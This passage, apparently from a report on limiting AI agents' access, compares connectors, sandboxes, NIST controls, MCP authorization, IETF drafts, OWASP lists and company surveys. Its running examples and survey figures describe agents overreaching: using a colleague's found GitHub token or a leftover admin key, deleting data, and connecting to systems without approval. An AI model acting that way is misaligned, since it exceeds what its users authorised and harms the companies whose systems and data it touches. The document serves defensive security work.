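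Connectors are also faster and more reliable. Anthropic says fetching messages through a Slack connector takes seconds, while navigating Slack on the screen takes much longer and produces more errors. Claude therefore tries a connector first, then a browser, and operates the desktop only as a last resort. OpenAI also recommends using a dedicated plugin where one exists.

An agent with a read-only mail connector may also have a browser logged in to the same mailbox. The agent can't delete a message through the connector, but it could do so in the browser. A narrow connector limits what an agent can do to an account only if the agent has no broader access to that account.

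Some work is impossible if an agent can't use the screen. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* lists internal dashboards, old systems and suppliers' portals among the tools that often have no connector. A company could build a connector for a portal its staff use every day, but is unlikely to build one for a site someone visits once. A coding agent also needs the screen to check whether a button is visible or to reproduce a fault that appears only in the graphical interface.

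A partial alternative is to let the agent keep using the screen but limit the requests that its clicks produce. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that does this. To act on a website, the browser has to send it a request in HTTP, the web's standard format, and that request reveals more about the action than a position on the screen does. In the invoice example, a rule could allow one request to forward the email and refuse requests to delete mail or create a forwarding rule.

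The website's developers have to describe what their site's requests mean. Someone also has to turn a task such as "forward the July invoice" into rules for those requests, and Christodorescu and colleagues consider automating this an open research problem. The method wouldn't cover most desktop applications, where a click may change a file without sending a web request.

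## What do existing access-control standards cover?

Few of the boundaries described so far are legal requirements. Existing standards call for least privilege, and some specify how a service should check a token, but they give little guidance on determining what access a task needs. They range from binding law to drafts that anyone may submit.

### Law, standards, protocols and advice

Laws on data security usually state a goal and leave the method to the company. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk. New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies is more specific and requires them to limit each user's access to what the user needs for their job. Because a job lasts much longer than a task, a developer's permanent access to a customer database could satisfy the New York rule and still be far too broad for an agent that is fixing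 a test.

Voluntary standards can become binding through law or contract. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes security controls that federal agencies must use and private companies may adopt. Developers need to follow a protocol specification only if they want their software to work with other software that follows it. Vendor guidance, such as AWS's advice on the length of agent sessions, binds nobody unless a contract refers to it.

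### Least privilege in SP 800-53

Control AC-6 in NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to give users, and processes acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. A coding agent is a process acting for a user, so the control covers it, although the current revision dates from 2020. Federal agencies must apply AC-6 to systems where a security failure would have a moderate or high impact, but NIST's minimum set of controls for low-impact systems omits it.

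Several numbered enhancements to AC-6 apply to the developer's laptop:

- AC-6(2) tells people with privileged accounts to use ordinary ones for everyday work. The developer would start the agent from an account without the cloud administrator key.
- AC-6(7) requires periodic reviews of privileges. A review should find the key left over from last month's outage, but the key might sit there for months before the next one.
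- AC-6(8) stops chosen software from running with more privileges than the user who launches it. An agent with all of the developer's rights would comply.
- AC-6(9) requires a log of privileged actions, which would help an investigator after the agent had used the key.

Whether the agent's access satisfies AC-6 depends on what the organisation counts as a task. The developer's usual access may be justified if the assigned task is to maintain the company's website, but nearly all of it is unnecessary if the task is to open one pull request. AC-6 doesn't specify which reading to use, and an organisation that already assigns access by job will probably choose the broader one.

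### Zero trust in SP 800-207

SP 800-207, also from 2020, describes zero trust, an approach in which a company doesn't trust a request just because it comes from inside the company's network. The company grants access to each resource separately, and only for one session. The document is guidance, but a 2022 White House memorandum required federal agencies to move towards zero trust.

For the pull request, the process would work like this:

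1. The agent asks to push a branch to the project repository.
2. A policy enforcement point, which sits in front of the repository, holds the request.
3. A policy engine considers who is asking, the condition of the laptop and the company's rules, and decides whether to allow the push.
4. A policy administrator tells the enforcement point to open or refuse the connection.

If the agent then tried to delete the production database, that request would need a separate decision. The policy engine could also refuse the colleague's GitHub token, even though the token is valid, because the request came from the developer's laptop. However, somebody has to write that rule, and requests to a hosted service such as GitHub have to pass through an enforcement point that the company or GitHub operates. The rule wouldn't stop the agent from using the developer's own cloud administrator key, because that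 request would come from the expected machine.

SP 800-207 briefly discusses software agents that manage a network's security. It warns that an attacker might turn such an agent into a confused deputy. It doesn't consider an agent that borrows a token to finish its own job.

### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST has started a project on AI agents but hasn't issued final guidance. Booth, Fisher and colleagues outlined the project in a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task. They also asked how to maintain least privilege when an agent's context changes, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The law firm Hogan Lovells writes in its summary, *Shaping the future of AI security*,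 that the project would test existing standards with commercial products and produce a practical guide for companies.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference talk that called the demonstration project "planned". In mid-November, however, the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described a potential project, and NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, was still collecting comments on whether a demonstration was the right approach. (The page writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of AI.) By then NIST had published a summary of the comments and two blog posts, the second of which was *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), in October.

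The first post, NIST's *Back to the Future*, criticises static API keys, broad roles and agents that run under a user's local account. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system operating it, and says that companies can issue short-lived, narrow tokens with existing standards. It also warns that an agent with strictly limited authorization may still find "orphaned credentials" and use them to gain more access. To address this, it recommends managing credentials better across the company, along with a hardened harness and a sandbox for local agents.

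A finished NIST guide could show a company how to connect these parts using products it can buy, which would help because the main obstacle is often the set-up work. The guide would still be voluntary for private companies, and a demonstration may not be able to answer the hardest question in the concept paper, which is how to set least privilege for an agent whose needs change.

### The Model Context Protocol

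The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has long treated authorization as optional. Under a May 2026 draft, a server that a client reaches over the web should follow the authorization specification, while a server that communicates directly with the harness on the same machine should take its credentials from the environment. If the developer ran a local GitHub server, the server's token would typically be in an environment variable, where an agent's commands might read it.

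MCP builds on OAuth for servers on the web. Since June 2025, its rules have required a client to name the server it wants a token for, and have forbidden that server from passing the token on to another service. The November 2025 version added incremental consent (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A client can begin with few permissions, and when a request needs another, the server names the missing scope so that the client can ask for it. The pull-request agent could begin with read access and receive permission to push only when the repair was ready. The procedure doesn't include a step for removing that permission after the push, and Yu and colleagues' experiment suggests that this omission would leave much of the exposure in place.

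The version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) current in December 2026 dates from 28 July. According to the announcement of its release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), authorization now aligns more closely with OAuth and OpenID Connect, a standard for logging in. This matters because, as Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, a single deployment can include a user, a host application and several clients and servers, some of them run by different organisations, and each has to determine which of the others to trust. Clearer rules reduce the chance that a token reaches the wrong server, but they don't establish whether the user's task justified the token.

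MCP also lets a server ask the user for information during a task. NIST warns that a server could use this feature to request a password, and notes that the specification tells developers not to use it for sensitive information.

### Drafts at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) accepts drafts from anyone. A draft gains some standing when a working group adopts it, but it must still pass further review before it is published as an RFC, and many drafts never are.

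WIMSE, the working group on workload identity, adopted the draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), and in September a working-group version called AIMS replaced it. It describes how to identify agents and authorise their requests by combining existing standards rather than defining a new protocol, and points out where those standards fall short.

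Under AIMS, the coding agent would have its own identifier and short-lived credentials, so a log could distinguish its actions from the developer's. SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* reports that the March version called static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity". SecureW2, a security vendor, also says that the draft "mandates" stronger credentials. That overstates the draft's force, because no working group had adopted it in March and the July version was meant to be informational. AIMS also would not stop the agent from using the colleague's token, which would still be a bearer token and so would work for whoever held it.

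Other proposals overlap with AIMS or compete with it. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares AIMS with two separate proposals, both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's version now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), an individual draft from Huawei, also proposes independent identities for agents. Flanagan's list of what an agent system needs begins with a way to represent the agent's goal, whom it is acting for and its limits. A standard for that would come closest to what the pull request needs, because a service could then check a request against the task as well as the token.

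Standards work on AI agents is at an early stage. The IETF's November 2026 meeting included an exploratory session on delegation and tracing agents' actions (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). The OAuth group held a series of meetings in the autumn on whether its older assumptions still suit agents, but Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that a proposal isn't a standard just because the group discusses it.

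### OWASP's lists of risks

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "Excessive Agency" in the 2025 edition of its top ten for applications built on language models. The entry, numbered LLM06, covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused it. It therefore applies to overreach as well as prompt injection. OWASP divides the causes into three:

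| Cause | Meaning | Example in the pull-request task |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | A tool can do things the task doesn't need | The GitHub tool can also delete repositories |
| Excessive permissions | The tool's credential reaches too far | The token covers every company repository |
| Excessive autonomy | Nobody checks a high-impact action | The agent can merge its own repair |

OWASP recommends fewer and narrower tools, minimal permissions, human approval for high-impact actions, and checks in the service itself instead of reliance on the model. It also advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command. Developers of coding agents can hardly follow that advice, because these agents need a shell to run tests and install software. The agent's credentials and sandbox therefore have to set the limits that a narrow tool would.

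*Agent Identity & Governance*, a security reference site, connects the entry to SP 800-53's controls on accounts and least privilege. It recommends removing a dangerous tool, such as one for mass deletion, rather than adding a confirmation that people can click through.

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate top ten list of risks for agentic applications. The risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory or context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust, and rogue agents. The colleague's GitHub token fits best under identity and privilege abuse, and the PocketOS deletion fits under both that and tool misuse. Developers can use the list to look for weaknesses in a design, but it isn't a certification and doesn't set a test that an agent must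 pass.

### The Singapore Consensus and government advice

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) came out of a meeting of AI researchers, companies and government bodies that May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, beginning with least privilege and traceable identity.

For the pull request, least privilege means granting access for the task rather than to a lasting agent identity. The company could still use a permanent identifier to trace the agent's work across tasks, as the second principle requires. A common shortcut is to register an agent once and attach a set of permissions to its account, which makes its work traceable but doesn't limit its access to what each task needs.

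The Consensus creates no legal duties. Bengio and colleagues say that the ten principles vary considerably in maturity. They also argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt those methods.

Governments have given similar advice, which is also not law. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published joint guidance. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it treats least privilege as critical. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the agencies recommend a distinct identity and tightly scoped privileges for every AI agent.

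### What the standards leave out

When a service receives a request, it typically asks whether the credential *c* is valid and whether the operation *op* is within its scope:

valid(*c*) and *op* ∈ scope(*c*).

The agent overreaches if *op* is outside *A*, the set of actions that the user's request authorises. The service's check doesn't consider *A*. GitHub accepts the push because the colleague's token is valid and permits it, even though the user's request didn't authorise it.

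The documents treat that token differently.

| Document | Kind | Who has to follow it | Effect on an agent that finds the colleague's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | Catalogue of controls | US federal agencies; others by choice or contract | Rules on storing and reviewing credentials may remove the token beforehand |
| SP 800-207 | Guidance | Nobody directly | The service can refuse the token if a policy ties it to the colleague's machine |
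| NIST's agent project | Early public consultation | Nobody | A warning about orphaned credentials, but no rule yet |
| MCP authorization | Protocol specification | Developers who choose to implement it | None if the agent contacts GitHub without MCP |
| AIMS | Working-group draft | Nobody yet | None while GitHub accepts the token from any holder |
| OWASP's lists | Community guidance | Nobody | A named risk and general advice |
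| Singapore Consensus | Expert report | Nobody | A principle, which the company has to put into practice |
| Product manuals | Vendor guidance | Nobody, unless a contract says so | Depends on the settings the user chooses |

SP 800-53 has an optional enhancement, IA-5(7), that forbids organisations from storing unencrypted passwords and keys in files. Following it would have kept the token out of the configuration file. But the rule governs how people store credentials, and it has no further effect on the agent once somebody has broken it.

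The standards also don't explain how to turn a task such as "fix the failing test" into a list of permissions. OAuth's rich authorization requests can express a precise scope once somebody has chosen it, but the methods for choosing it, such as Progent and Noyan's classifier, are still research. An OpenID Foundation group told NIST in March about a related problem, which is that agents expect fine-grained answers from access systems that are still maturing in use (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

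Existing rules on combinations of permissions were written mainly for people with stable jobs. Control AC-5 in SP 800-53 requires separation of duties, for example by having different employees approve and make a payment. Control AC-4 lets an organisation restrict where information may flow. A company could apply both to an agent, but it would have to identify the dangerous combinations itself and track what the agent had read across different services.

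### What companies report

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies have given agents access without these controls, although the published accounts are unclear on important details. AsiaAI.FYI's *AI Agent Risks* (2026) summarises a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates of 202 technology and security executives at large companies. The survey found that 65% of the companies had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, and 29.2% had seen this cause a measurable impact. Only 32.7% had implemented least privilege, yet 94% of respondents were confident that their agents didn't exceed the permissions they needed.

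If all 202 executives answered both questions, at least 59% must have both expressed that confidence and reported an agent going out of scope. Some may have fixed the problem after the incident. Others may not know what their agents do, since 46% said they couldn't fully trace the previous 30 days of activity.

The 65% figure is the share of companies with at least one incident, not the rate at which agents overreach. A company that ran a million tasks counts the same as one that ran a hundred. An action outside the intended scope could also come from prompt injection or a badly configured tool. AsiaAI.FYI's account is an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report, and it names the research firm but no sponsor. The figure is enough to show that such incidents are common among the companies surveyed, but not to compare products or controls.

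A larger survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Of those surveyed, 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. About a quarter had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval, and similar shares had seen one access data it shouldn't have or start an unapproved action. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes.

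Zorz doesn't name a sponsor for the survey either, but quotes an executive at Illumio, which sells software for limiting connections between systems and would benefit from greater concern about agents' access. The executive says that companies put off defining an agent's permissions because they don't want to disrupt useful work, and rarely do it later. About a quarter of respondents chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, fewer than chose any other option. Some of the others may also have such a definition but rely more on other controls.
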